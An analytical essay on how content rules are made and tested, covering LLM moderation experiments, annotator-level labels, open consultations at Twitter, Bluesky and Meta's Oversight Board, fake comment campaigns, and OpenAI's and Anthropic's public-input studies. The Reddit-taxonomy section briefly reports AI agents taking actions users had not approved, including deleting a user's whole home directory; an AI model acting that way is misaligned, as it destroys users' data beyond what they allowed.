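The researchers also asked the two models which rules supported their decisions on posts that Bluesky had labelled. Neither model cited 40.1% of the 177 rules. Some of these rules may be unnecessary, but others may cover content missing from the sample. A model's explanation also may not reflect how it reached its decision. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that human annotators similarly record which part of the guideline they applied to each item. Such a record would have shown readers of OpenAI's 2022 dataset which items annotators excused as quotations.

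Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested whether models change their answers when the rule changes. They had four models judge the same texts under separate criteria, including one for harmful intent and another for usable instructions for causing harm. A text asking how to kill a person and get away with it expresses harmful intent but provides no instructions, so it is unsafe under the first criterion and safe under the second. Llama 3.1 labelled it unsafe under both.

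When these two criteria required different labels, the models got both right in only 6% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. This matters for policies that rely on the distinction, such as OpenAI's current categories, which separate intent to self-harm from instructions for it. Even if a critic persuaded a company to improve the wording of such a rule, the labels might change little.

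The labels used as correct answers in this test are uncertain. GPT-4.1 scored each text on six features, and a formula turned the scores into labels. On 200 examples, the majority vote of five human annotators matched these labels 84% of the time for intent and 98% for instructions. Faulty labels may therefore explain some of the apparent failures, but probably not most. Newer models may also do better than the four in the test.

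### Publishing each annotator's label

When a guideline leaves room for doubt, a single published label hides how much annotators disagreed. If three of five annotators call the remark about Northlanders hateful, the dataset may give it the same label as a post that all five called hateful.

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) urges publishers to release every annotator's labels, preferably under anonymous identifiers. Percentages alone would show a three-to-two vote, but not whether the same two people were outvoted each time. The paper also recommends that publishers describe how they recruited annotators and share demographic information where they can do so responsibly.

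Their evidence comes from eight labelling tasks in three datasets. For "disgust", 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label. For sentiment (whether a text is positive), agreement was similarly low for about a third of 1,481 annotators. Some of these people may have been careless. In the sentiment data, the average kappa with the majority was 0.42 for white annotators and 0.37 for black annotators. This difference was statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group. Agreement did not differ significantly by gender or politics. This is good evidence that majority votes leave out many individuals, but weaker evidence that they leave out particular social groups.

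Google researchers later published a dataset with far more labels per item. For *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people in the United States rated the same 350 conversations between people and a chatbot. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast, leaving 104 ratings per conversation. A second set has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in the United States and India.

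In the smaller set, the majority of raters and Google's in-house safety experts disagreed on 34% of conversations. In 30%, the experts chose unsafe and the majority chose safe, and in 4% it was the other way round. The experts also write guidelines for raters, so they may have applied the company's rules more strictly while others relied on their own judgement. The conversations came from people trying to provoke the chatbot, so these figures don't apply to ordinary use. Aroyo and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully separate sincere disagreement from mistakes. Still, a critic can see whether 5% or 45% of raters objected to a conversation that the majority called safe.

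Few publishers could pay for 100 ratings per item. *VEILED-SH* (2026), a dataset on indirect expressions of self-harm, uses a cheaper approach. Six practitioners labelled the same set of items, and the researchers kept each practitioner's judgements as a separate standard for testing systems. Six people can't represent a profession, but readers can at least see where these six disagree.

The main objection is privacy. Google's survey for DICES asked about sexual orientation and disability as well as race, age and gender. Raters signed a consent form and could decline to answer, and the published data uses anonymous identifiers. But the smaller set lists each rater's gender, race and age group, which allows 30 combinations for 104 people, an average of three to four people each. Someone who knew a colleague had taken part might therefore narrow the search to a few raters and see how each one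 judged conversations about race or politics.

Removing the demographic fields reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) grouped annotators by their labelling patterns and found that different demographic features were common in different groups, so labels alone can carry some personal information. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) warns that knowing more about annotators is sometimes irrelevant and may violate their privacy.

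*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that publishing individual labels is usually low-risk if identifiers are random and the labels are only loosely linked to institutions and times. That argument concerns medical data, where annotators are usually consenting professionals. It is less convincing for hate speech, where a label on an insult to a religion may reveal the annotator's own beliefs.

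A publisher can often get much of the benefit with less personal data. Random identifiers are enough to show which items divided annotators and whether the same people were repeatedly outvoted. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) found that questions about people's online preferences were a useful and less invasive alternative to extensive demographic questions for predicting how they will rate content. Preference questions can't replace demographic data when a critic wants to know whether black and white annotators read a dialect differently.

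### How many guidelines are public?

Most research datasets come without a guideline that outsiders could reuse. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language processing from 2018 to 2025. Guidelines were available for 34.1% of the tasks, and the papers reported any annotator training for only 18.7%. The true share with available guidelines may be lower, because the search favoured papers that emphasise human annotation.

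*Toxic language detection* (2023), a review of Arabic harmful-language datasets, similarly found only 11 works that had published their guideline. Another seven described the process at length, but most gave little more than generic definitions with examples. *A systematic review of Hate Speech automatic detection using Natural Language Processing* (2021) cites a more favourable finding by Poletto and others, that about two-thirds of datasets report agreement, guidelines, definitions and examples. Reporting something about a guideline is easier than releasing the whole text, which may explain much of the difference.

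Asking researchers to disclose more has had no clear effect. In 2022 the main conferences in the field introduced a checklist that covers annotation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that reporting was already improving before the checklist and improved more slowly after it.

Their figure of 34.1% also depends on a judgement that their guideline did not fully settle. Annotators had to decide whether "someone could realistically repeat the annotation" with the published material. Two people who read the same paper agreed on this only 66.2% of the time, and their agreement corrected for chance, on a measure similar to kappa, was 0.328.

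## How have open consultations changed content rules?

Some companies have tried open consultation, in which they publish a draft rule and invite anyone to comment before they adopt it. This gives critics who think the rule itself is wrong a chance to change its wording. Better annotation guidelines and cleaner labels won't satisfy these critics, because both only help a company apply the rule more faithfully.

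Comparing the draft with the final text shows what changed after the comments. To attribute a change to the comments, one would also want to know that people asked for it and that the company wasn't going to make it anyway. Companies seldom publish enough to show what they would have done without the comments.

### Twitter's rule on dehumanising language

On 25 September 2018, Twitter (now X) published a draft rule and asked all its users for feedback. Until then, it had developed its rules through research and with help from experts and its own advisory council. The draft read, "You may not dehumanize anyone based on membership in an identifiable group", and Twitter's stated reason was that such speech can lead to harm offline. Comparing a group to animals or viruses would count as dehumanising, as would reducing it to a tool for some purpose.

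Twitter already prohibited attacks and threats against people based on ten characteristics, including race, gender and religion. The draft also covered language with no direct target, so posting "Northlanders are rats" to nobody in particular would break the rule. It extended protection to any group identifiable by a shared characteristic, and its examples added occupation, political beliefs, location and social practices to the original ten.

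Twitter's comment form stayed open for two weeks and drew more than 8,000 responses from over 30 countries. *Updating our rules against hateful conduct* (July 2019) reported that respondents found the term "identifiable groups" too broad. Many wanted to be allowed to use dehumanizing language about hate groups and political groups. Others wanted to keep calling their fans "kittens" and "monsters". People also asked for clearer language with more examples, and many doubted that Twitter would enforce the rule consistently.

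The rule Twitter adopted was much narrower. According to Gizmodo, it consisted of one new sentence banning "the dehumanisation of a group of people based on their religion". The table shows how each version would apply to some invented posts. A post allowed under this rule might still break another one.

| Post | Draft, September 2018 | Adopted rule, July 2019 | After the extension of December 2020 |
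|---|---|---|---|
| "[Members of a religion] are rats" | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| "Northlanders are rats" | Forbidden | Not covered | Forbidden |
| "Bankers are leeches" | Forbidden | Not covered | Not covered |
| "My fans are little monsters" | Possibly forbidden | Not covered | Not covered |

The comments explain the last two rows well. Respondents objected that the draft was too broad, and Twitter dropped the parts that made it so. But the comments don't explain the second row. Twitter could have met the objections about politicians and fans by going back to the ten characteristics it already protected, and in the feedback it described, nobody asked it to leave out race or nationality.

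Twitter said it made that decision because it needed to understand more before protecting other groups in the same way. Its open questions included how to treat slurs that a group has reclaimed and how to account for differences in power between groups. Both are difficult, and reclaimed slurs probably come up more often with race and sexuality than with religion. Twitter also trained its reviewers for longer in response to the doubts about enforcement, and a narrow rule is easier to teach.

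Rashad Robinson, president of the racial justice group Color of Change, said that Twitter's failure to ban all dehumanising speech at once cast doubt on its commitment. He suspected that the company's leaders feared a conservative backlash. KQED's *Twitter Bans 'Dehumanizing' Speech Toward Religious Groups, But Not Racial Groups (Yet)*, an Associated Press story, reports that Facebook already had a similar ban covering race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. Twitter could therefore have written a wider rule, though Facebook's attempts to separate "filthy" from "filth" suggest that such a rule was hard to apply well.

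One of the more detailed responses, *Twitter* (2018) by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, argued that the draft invited overly broad interpretation. It asked the company to distinguish kinds of hate speech by severity and to publish case studies. It also pointed out that the definition referred to "language", which left it unclear whether the rule covered memes and videos. Twitter partly met the request for examples. DW's *Twitter bans posts calling religious groups vermin* (2019) mentions sample posts comparing religious communities to maggots, rats and viruses. But the one-sentence rule had no levels of severity.

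ARTICLE 19 also complained that the consultation form left no room for detailed analysis, that it came in only eight languages, and that Twitter said little about how it would use the answers. The last complaint proved justified, because Twitter reduced 8,000 responses to three themes without saying how many people had raised each. Outsiders therefore can't tell how common the fans' objection was.

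Twitter then extended the rule to age, disability and disease in March 2020, and to race, ethnicity and national origin that December. A spokesperson said the company had planned from the start to add groups after testing, according to a Reuters report carried by DispatchLIVE (2020). Color Of Change (2020) credited its own members and a coalition that had campaigned for years. Twitter's account has some support, because in 2019 the company called the religion rule "a starting point" and said it was looking to expand it, but the campaign may still have affected the timing. The December extension came more than two years after the consultation closed, and neither Twitter nor Color Of Change credited the 8,000 respondents with the changes.

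A company can also undo a rule without consulting anyone, and Twitter's open consultation in 2018 did not oblige it to hold another. In April 2023, under new ownership, Twitter appeared to have deleted a different part of the same policy, a 2018 ban on deliberately calling transgender people by their former names. Fortune (2023) reports that GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group, called the change covert. Twitter also said it would put warning labels on some posts it would previously have removed as hateful.

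### Bluesky's community guidelines

Bluesky lets users choose their own feeds and add moderation services run by other people. In June 2025, Bellack complained in *Bluesky trust and safety is too important to be left to Bluesky* that the company was open about almost everything except how it set and enforced its rules. He proposed handing that work to an independent council.

Two months later, Bluesky published new draft guidelines and gave people two weeks to comment, as Twitter had. Its *Updated Terms and Policies* (2025) invited comments on the community guidelines but not on the new terms of service, privacy policy or copyright policy. Bluesky also had little room to change some of the guidelines, because it had rewritten them partly to comply with British, European and American law.

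More than 14,000 people responded to Bluesky's consultation, and the final text appeared on 19 September, three weeks after the deadline. Bluesky's *Building Healthier Social Media* (2025) lists three changes based on the feedback: a better structure, more specific language, and a new section protecting journalism, education, advocacy and mental health content.

The first entry is doubtful. Bluesky said it had organised the rules under four principles, beginning with "Safety First", but its August announcement had already described a draft with the same four principles. Commenters may have improved the arrangement within each part, but the overall structure did not come from them.

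Readers can check the other two entries against passages of the draft quoted at the time by PPC Land (2025), a marketing news site, and against a description in Connected Places' *ATmosphere Report*, a newsletter on decentralised social networks. The final wording is from Bluesky's *Community Guidelines* (2025). The quotations cover only parts of the draft, so some of these differences may be smaller than they look.

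| Subject | Draft, August 2025 | Final text, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected groups | Race, ethnicity, religion, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability "or other protected traits" | Also names age, caste, disease, sex, and immigrant, refugee or asylum-seeker status |
| Private messages | No sharing without consent | No unauthorised sharing of sensitive messages, unless it is in the public interest |
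| Reporting and research | Allowed on listed subjects, such as crime, violence and mental health | Allowed on "matters of public interest, safety, or legal significance" |
| Stories of recovery | Allowed to raise awareness or foster support | Allowed to promote healing and support "rather than encouraging harmful behavior" |
| Fiction and art | May depict "violence or sensitive topics" if labelled and not glorifying harm | May depict violence if clearly fictional or artistic and not glorifying real-world harm |
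| Recognised art showing minors | Allowed if not sexualised | No specific exception |

The longer list of protected groups supports Bluesky's claim about specific language. The "new section" gathers and rewords exceptions for journalism, education and recovery that were already in the draft, which makes them easier to cite in an appeal. The exceptions for art seem to have become narrower, which is odd because Bluesky said it had especially heard from people worried about creative expression.

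I think the change on private messages matters most to users. Under the draft, as Connected Places described it, an employee who posted a manager's threatening message could have broken the rule, but the final text allows the employee to argue that publication was in the public interest. Somebody may well have asked for this change, but Bluesky did not publish the comments it received. There is no sign of such a request in the public replies, since the remarks on this clause that Connected Places noted favoured the ban.

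The newsletter's writer read all the replies and quote posts responding to Bluesky's request for feedback and found that few were about the text. Many people complained about how Bluesky enforced existing rules, especially on posts asking for money. Others feared a ban on queer and adult content, though the draft expressly allowed consensual adult content. A company can't easily answer such comments by editing a clause, but it may learn more from them about what users want than it would from suggestions about wording.

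Despite the consultation, artists protested when the final text appeared. They objected to a ban on sexual content involving non-consensual activity, "including synthetic, simulated, illustrated, or animated versions". GamesMarkt, a trade publication, described the mention of artificial depictions as new and reported that more than three-quarters of about 3,400 reposts of the announcement were quote posts, a common form of protest. The newsletter Uncensored Artists concluded that the clause was not new. That seems the better reading, because the older guideline already forbade "depictions of non-consensual sexual activity", and drawings are depictions. The explicit wording might still lead reviewers to remove more drawings.

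Bluesky also announced that, "after considering this feedback", it would enforce its rules more strictly and restrict accounts sooner, though the commenters it had just singled out were worried about having less freedom to speak. Other respondents may have asked for stricter enforcement, and the complaints about harassment on the site were real, but the company gave no figures. Outsiders can't tell whether Bluesky was following its commenters or using them to justify a decision it had already made.

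### An expert proposal

Daphne Keller, Martin Husovec and Mallory Knodel, who study platforms and regulation, raised a problem that the draft did not cover. Other developers can build apps on the network that Bluesky uses, and each app has to deal with legal demands to remove content. Their submission, Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Bluesky Community Guidelines Input* (2025), proposes that a credible provider, preferably Bluesky, maintain a shared body of "presumptively legal" posts.

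The provider would leave out anything it knew it had a legal reason to remove, such as known child abuse material or posts that a credible notice had identified as unlawful. It would keep lawful posts that broke only Bluesky's own guidelines, so another app could still show a crude cartoon that Bluesky had removed. A small developer would not have to repeat the legal work for the whole network. The scholars conceded that nobody could guarantee the legality of every post and that differences between national laws would make the task harder.

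Neither the final guidelines nor the announcement mentions the proposal. The omission isn't quite a rejection, because the submission said that it concerned the wider network and not the rules for Bluesky's app. The scholars used the consultation because it was open to them, and the people drafting the guidelines may not have had the authority to act on the proposal. A short reply would have told the scholars where to send it.

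### Meta's Oversight Board

The influence of consultation is easier to trace at the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that Meta set up and funds through a trust. Besides deciding individual cases, the Board issues "policy advisory opinions" when Meta asks for advice on a rule. It takes public comments and publishes its opinion with reasons, and Meta has to respond publicly.

In 2023 Meta asked the Oversight Board about "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". Meta removed posts that used the word for anyone on its list of dangerous people, because it assumed the word was praise. But speakers also use it for people who die in accidents or as civilians in war. According to the Board, the word accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on Meta's platforms.

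The Board received 101 public comments. Some argued that calling a terrorist a martyr glorifies violence, while others said that the blanket rule silenced ordinary speech by Arabic speakers and Muslims. In March 2024 the Board recommended that Meta stop treating the word as a violation in itself. It said Meta should remove such a post only if it broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent to use or carry a weapon (or advocacy of doing so), or a reference to an attack or similar event that Meta has listed.

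Meta accepted the change that July. A news report that calls a dead militant commander "shaheed" can now stay up, but Meta may still remove the same words if they appear beside a picture of a rifle. The final rule closely follows a published recommendation, which is stronger evidence of influence than anything in the Twitter or Bluesky case.

However, it is stronger evidence of the Board's influence than of the commenters'. The Board also consulted experts and questioned Meta. Meta had begun to review the rule in 2020 because of concern about excessive removals, but had failed to reach agreement internally. The comments may have supplied arguments, but the Board may have contributed mainly by settling that dispute.

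The Oversight Board tracks its recommendations and separates those Meta has published proof of implementing from those Meta has only reported implementing. This distinction is useful because reviewers and classifiers may keep removing posts that the policy now allows. Meta also doesn't always consult outsiders before changing its rules. It rewrote its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025, and the Board later criticised it for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure.

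### Who answers?

PPC Land reports more than 13 million Bluesky users, so the 14,000 respondents were at most about one in a thousand of them. Twitter's 8,000 respondents were roughly one in 40,000 of its monthly users. A random sample of 8,000 people would be large enough for most surveys, but people who answer an open call choose themselves. They have heard about it, have time and usually care strongly about the outcome. Someone who left the platform because of abuse is unlikely to see the form.

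Twitter seems to have modelled its comment period on US government rulemaking, according to the Benton Institute's *Twitter Releases New Policy on 'Dehumanizing Speech'*, and researchers have studied this problem for longer there. Federal agencies publish a proposed rule, usually post the comments publicly, and must respond to the significant ones. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason and Susan Webb Yackee examined about 30 rules and nearly 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001 and found that agencies appeared to change rules to suit business commenters but not other interest groups. Businesses can pay for lawyers and technical evidence, so their comments may have been more useful as well as more numerous.

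Sending many comments seems to help less than sending detailed ones. In *Lost in the flood?* (2020), Steven Balla and colleagues studied more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns at the Environmental Protection Agency and found the agency less responsive to them than to detailed technical comments. An official can use a counterexample to revise a clause, but ten thousand copies of one letter mostly show that an organisation can reach a lot of people. Detail doesn't guarantee that a comment will change the rules, though, as the Stanford proposal shows.

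Large numbers of comments are also easy to fake. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, and received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry submitted about 8.5 million of them in favour of repeal, many under the names of real people who had not agreed. One college student submitted 7.7 million against repeal under invented names.

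The genuine comments seem to have had little effect on the result. Ryan Singel, then at Stanford, isolated about 800,000 comments that were not copies or form letters and found that 99.7% opposed repeal. The commission could still legally vote for repeal, and did, because an agency must consider the arguments in comments but does not have to follow the majority.

Language models make Singel's method less useful, since they can write a different comment for every name. In 2019, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, had an older model write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a federal website. People shown a mixture of real and generated comments did no better than chance at telling them apart. Weiss then told the agency which comments to remove.

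Advocacy firms now sell AI tools for running comment campaigns. In June 2025 the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area rejected a plan to phase out gas heaters after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, an AI-assisted campaign platform, the Los Angeles Times later reported. A few of the people the agency contacted said they had not sent the comments submitted in their names. The regulator might have rejected the plan without the campaign, and a person who uses AI to express a sincere opinion is not committing fraud. But officials could not easily tell the sincere comments from the rest.

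A flood of comments poses the greatest risk to a company that treats them as votes. A company looking for gaps in a draft can use a good counterexample no matter who or what wrote it, and the main risk is that staff may never reach it. Publishing the comments would let outsiders look for copies and campaigns. Neither Twitter nor Bluesky published theirs, so their totals of 8,000 and 14,000 are a poor guide to how many separate points people made.

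### Complaints that nobody asked for

Researchers can also learn what people object to by reading posts that no company asked for. For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, researchers at Google and the University of Edinburgh started with 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model picked out 575,000 posts about harms from AI and summarised them. It then extracted short descriptions of the problems, such as "API token leaks", merged similar ones, and arranged the 20,000 most common into a harm taxonomy with 12 categories and 47 subcategories.

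The researchers gave the model no existing taxonomy, so they could compare its result with one that experts had made. Of the 24 subdomains in the MIT AI Risk Repository, the Reddit taxonomy fully covered 13, partly covered eight and missed three, including abstract concerns such as the concentration of power. It also had subcategories that the experts' list lacked, such as unfair pay algorithms for delivery drivers and grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. A consultation on a draft about hate or violence would be unlikely to bring up either topic.

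It can also reveal new problems sooner. Posts about AI agents taking actions that their users had not approved rose steeply in early 2026, as agents that could operate a computer became common. One user returned to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. A company that consults its users every few years would have missed the period when such complaints first appeared.

The method has considerable errors. When the researchers checked 50 posts that the model had selected, only 35 were about harm from AI, which suggests that about 170,000 of the 575,000 selected posts were not. They report a recall of 97%, but they calculated it on a sample with equal numbers of selected and rejected posts, whereas the model had rejected about nine posts in ten. One of the 50 rejected posts they checked was relevant. If the same share of all rejected posts were relevant, the model would have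 missed about 100,000 and its recall would be nearer 80%. One post is too few for a reliable estimate, but the reported figure is probably too high.

Frequency is a poor guide to importance here too. User frustration was the most common category, at 45% of the posts, but much of it was routine complaints about products. The researchers acknowledge that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. People who post about a bad experience are also self-selected, like people who fill in a form.

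The people writing these posts also don't propose rules. Someone mourning an AI companion has identified a harm, but has not considered whether a company should keep old models running, give notice before retiring them or discourage such attachments. A company could use posts like these to decide what to consult about, then publish a draft that people can criticise. To hear from people who would neither post a complaint nor respond to the consultation, it would have to recruit them.

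## How are a recruited panel's judgements turned into rule changes?

People on a recruited panel usually judge examples rather than draft rules, so someone else has to infer a rule from their judgements, put it into words and decide whether to adopt it. In August 2025, OpenAI described how it took these steps in a study of public views on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

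### How the Model Spec works

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since the first draft of May 2024. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one at the higher level.

| Level | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | Never produce sexual content involving minors |
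| System | OpenAI, through messages it adds to a conversation | No erotica or extreme gore, except in contexts such as science, news and art |
| Developer | Developers who build products on the models | Give medical, legal and financial information, but not definitive professional advice |
| User | Users as well, if they ask explicitly | No gratuitous abuse |
| Guideline | Users and developers, even by implication | No swearing, unless the user asks for, say, a realistic pirate |

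Many rules come with a sample prompt, a compliant answer and an answer that breaks the rule. In one example, a user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. The compliant answer expresses concern and suggests a crisis line, while the rule-breaking answer recommends hardware stores.

OpenAI said that the higher a rule's level, the less likely the company is to change it in response to public input. The public therefore has the least influence over rules that users can't override, and the most over defaults that users can already change for themselves.

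### What the participants judged

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, leaving an average of roughly 37 people in each of the other countries, too few to say much about opinion in any of them. Participants could explain their choices in their own language but had to be able to read English, which excludes many people in countries such as Mexico and Japan. Those who remain are probably better educated than average.

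OpenAI gave participants invented prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers, and did not ask them to read the Spec. One prompt, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, asks for a "steamy novella" about honeymooners in Santorini and says explicit language is fine. Each prompt came with four answers, three that OpenAI had generated to cover a range of realistic opinions and one from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. For each of five to 20 prompts, participants ranked the answers, explained their ranking, scored some ready-made criteria for a good answer and wrote further criteria.

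I think this was a sensible way to question people who have never read a content policy. Almost everyone will agree that an AI model should be both helpful and safe, but someone who has to choose between an explicit story and a tamer one reveals how they weigh the two. The drawback is that OpenAI chose the prompts, so a participant who was upset that a company had discontinued an AI companion, as some Reddit users were, had no obvious place to mention it.

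The participants also judged each prompt in isolation, so someone who preferred the explicit novella did not have to consider how a company would keep it from children. OpenAI lists this among the study's limitations, along with having generated the answers before it changed how its models handle risky requests.

### How a model ranked the same answers

To compare the participants' rankings with the Spec, OpenAI gave the Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and told the model to rank the same four answers according to it. OpenAI calls this model the Model Spec Ranker.

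Suppose a participant ranks four answers A, B, C, D, and the ranker orders them B, A, C, D. The two rankings differ only on the pair A and B, so they agree on five of the six pairs, or 83%.

OpenAI found that people agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time on average. If that figure counts agreement on pairs, random rankings would agree 50% of the time, so the agreement corrected for chance would be (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which is reasonably good but less impressive than 80% sounds. Agreement was high on expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

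The 80% score depends partly on how the ranker interpreted vague passages, so it doesn't show that people agree with 80% of the Spec. OpenAI gives the example of a statement that the model should "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". One reader might take this to favour a one-sided essay with no comment, while another might take it to favour an essay followed by a note on opposing views. Using a different model as the ranker could therefore produce a different score from the same Spec and the same participants.

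A more serious problem is that OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which it acknowledges probably affected the rankings. The model may have been able to predict which answers people tend to like without the Spec. One could test this by having it rank the answers again without the Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, the wording of the Spec would explain little of the result.

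Low agreement is also ambiguous. If 60% of participants prefer the explicit novella to the tame one and 40% prefer the reverse, no ranker can agree with more than 60% of them on that pair. The gap on sexual content could mean that the Spec differed from the public's views, or that the public was divided. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research.

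### Two ways to write a proposal

OpenAI tried two methods of turning the gaps into proposed changes.

In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the rankings and explanations where participants and the ranker disagreed, then suggested new wording for the Spec. The ranker ranked the answers again under the new wording, and the system selected proposals that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. OpenAI ran one version on large batches of conversations to find broad patterns, and another on one conversation at a time to find subtler problems. The two versions produced many of the same proposals.

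In the other method, a researcher read the participants' judgements as a whole and proposed changes. A reasoning model then classified each participant's written explanation as supporting the intent of the change, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it.

The automated method missed some nuances, such as the researcher's inference about one conversation that participants would value an answer that recognised indirect suicidal intent. It also uses the same ranker to find the gaps and to test the proposals, so a proposal could pass because that model happens to respond well to the wording, even if people would read it differently.

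The researcher's method is slow, and OpenAI expects it to scale poorly with more participants. It also relies heavily on one person's interpretation. The model's check offers some protection against the researcher overestimating support for a favourite idea, but it can't identify ideas the researcher overlooked.

Both methods have to generalise from single cases. Suppose most participants prefer an answer that calls astrology worthless to one that politely describes what astrologers believe. They may want the model to criticise pseudoscience whenever it comes up, or only when a user asks for an opinion. Or they may just have found the first answer better written. Participants' explanations of their rankings will help, but few participants will say how far the principle should extend.

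OpenAI acknowledges that its reading of participants' judgements may differ from what they meant. It could have checked by showing them the proposed wording, with examples of how it would change the model's answers, but it did not. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, published in February 2025, had already mentioned pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules as well as model behaviour.

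### What OpenAI adopted and refused

The proposals then went to internal review. Reviewers weighed the participants' preferences against OpenAI's safety policy, changes already under way, and risks the study could not measure. The research team revised the proposals by hand during these discussions.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the study, gives the old and new wording of one adopted change and describes two proposals that OpenAI did not accept. OwnYourAI calls this change "one of the adopted changes", so there were probably others. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same three outcomes.

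| Proposal | OpenAI's decision | Model Spec of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever its subject | Adopted | Contains the new wording |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused, because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting | Forbids content designed to manipulate the views of particular people or groups, at root level |
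| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred, because safeguards need more research and product work | Restricts erotica, at system level |

The adopted wording reached the Spec. The old text, as OwnYourAI quotes it, allowed "general persuasive political content" unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. A cautious reader could have taken "general" to exclude a speech for a named candidate. Two months after the study, the Spec allowed political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", and a new sentence extended this to any topic, politician, party or campaign. In the Spec's examples, the model should write a speech on why "Candidate X" is the best choice, but refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor.

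This change is to a root-level rule, the kind OpenAI said was least likely to change, but it only clarifies what the rule already meant, which OpenAI distinguishes from a change of principle. OpenAI's usage policies still prohibited political campaigning at the time, so a user could get the speech from the model and then break those policies by using it in a campaign.

I find the refusal on tailored content easy to defend. A participant who ranks four answers to one prompt is judging a single persuasive letter, and may reasonably like it. The risk comes from somebody who generates a million letters, each adapted to its reader, which the study did not cover. The panel had less to do with the decision on erotica. According to the October 2025 Spec, many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" after the first draft in 2024, so the participants confirmed a demand that OpenAI already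 knew about. They could not solve the problem of safeguards.

Two other passages in that Spec deal with concerns similar to those in the study. One tells the model to respond supportively to indirect signs of suicidal intent, like those the researcher had noticed. The other is an example in which the model agrees to criticise "conversion therapy", with the comment that the model can critique pseudoscientific practices. These passages may also have resulted from the study, but OpenAI was making other changes at the time. The section on suicide also covers delusions and mania, so it may come from wider work on mental health.

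New wording in the Spec doesn't guarantee that the models will behave differently. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that training may lag behind the text, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. OpenAI also released a set of test scenarios covering as many of the Spec's statements as possible. Testing the models on political requests before and after the change in wording would show whether the panel had affected the responses users receive.

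### What others can test with the data

OpenAI published the participants' input as a dataset. Since the rankings are personal opinions, the data is most useful for checking how OpenAI interpreted them.

For example, researchers can repeat the comparison with a ranker from another company, or with no Spec. They can measure how often participants agreed with one another, which would show whether 80% is close to the best any ranker could achieve. They can also give the same ranker the versions of the Spec from before and after the political change. If the new wording captures what participants wanted, the ranker should agree with them more often on political prompts when it uses the later version.

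Independent readers could also check OpenAI's proposals against the written explanations, which LLMBase reports are in several languages. They would infer a rule from the explanations before seeing the proposals, then compare the two. If several teams inferred different rules from the same explanations, that would be a reason to distrust any one team's version, including OpenAI's.

The dataset can't replace a new panel. It contains no opinions on prompts that OpenAI did not select, or on the final wording. It will also become less useful over time for comparing rankers, because developers can train new models on it. A later model might then agree closely with the participants because it had learned their answers.

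### Letting participants write the principles

In 2023, Anthropic gave a panel more control over the wording through Collective Constitutional AI, a project it ran with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. The name refers to Anthropic's method of training a model to judge answers against a written list of principles, or "constitution". About 1,000 American adults voted on statements about how an AI model should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 35 each.

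The voting platform, Polis, groups participants who vote alike. It found two groups here, though they agreed on most statements. The researchers kept statements with broad support in both groups, merged duplicates and reworded the results as principles for training. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

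Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two did about equally well in language and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in a test covering nine social dimensions, such as age and disability. Anthropic therefore measured how public input affected a model's behaviour, while OpenAI described only the changes to the text.

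OpenAI's method has the advantage that participants had to choose between actual answers. A company can't tell from a vote for objectivity whether its model should write a one-sided speech for a candidate, and two people who vote for the same principle may want opposite answers. But Anthropic's participants voted on statements close to the final principles, so there was less room to misread their views. A company could combine the two methods by having participants judge examples first and then vote on rules that researchers had drafted from those judgements.

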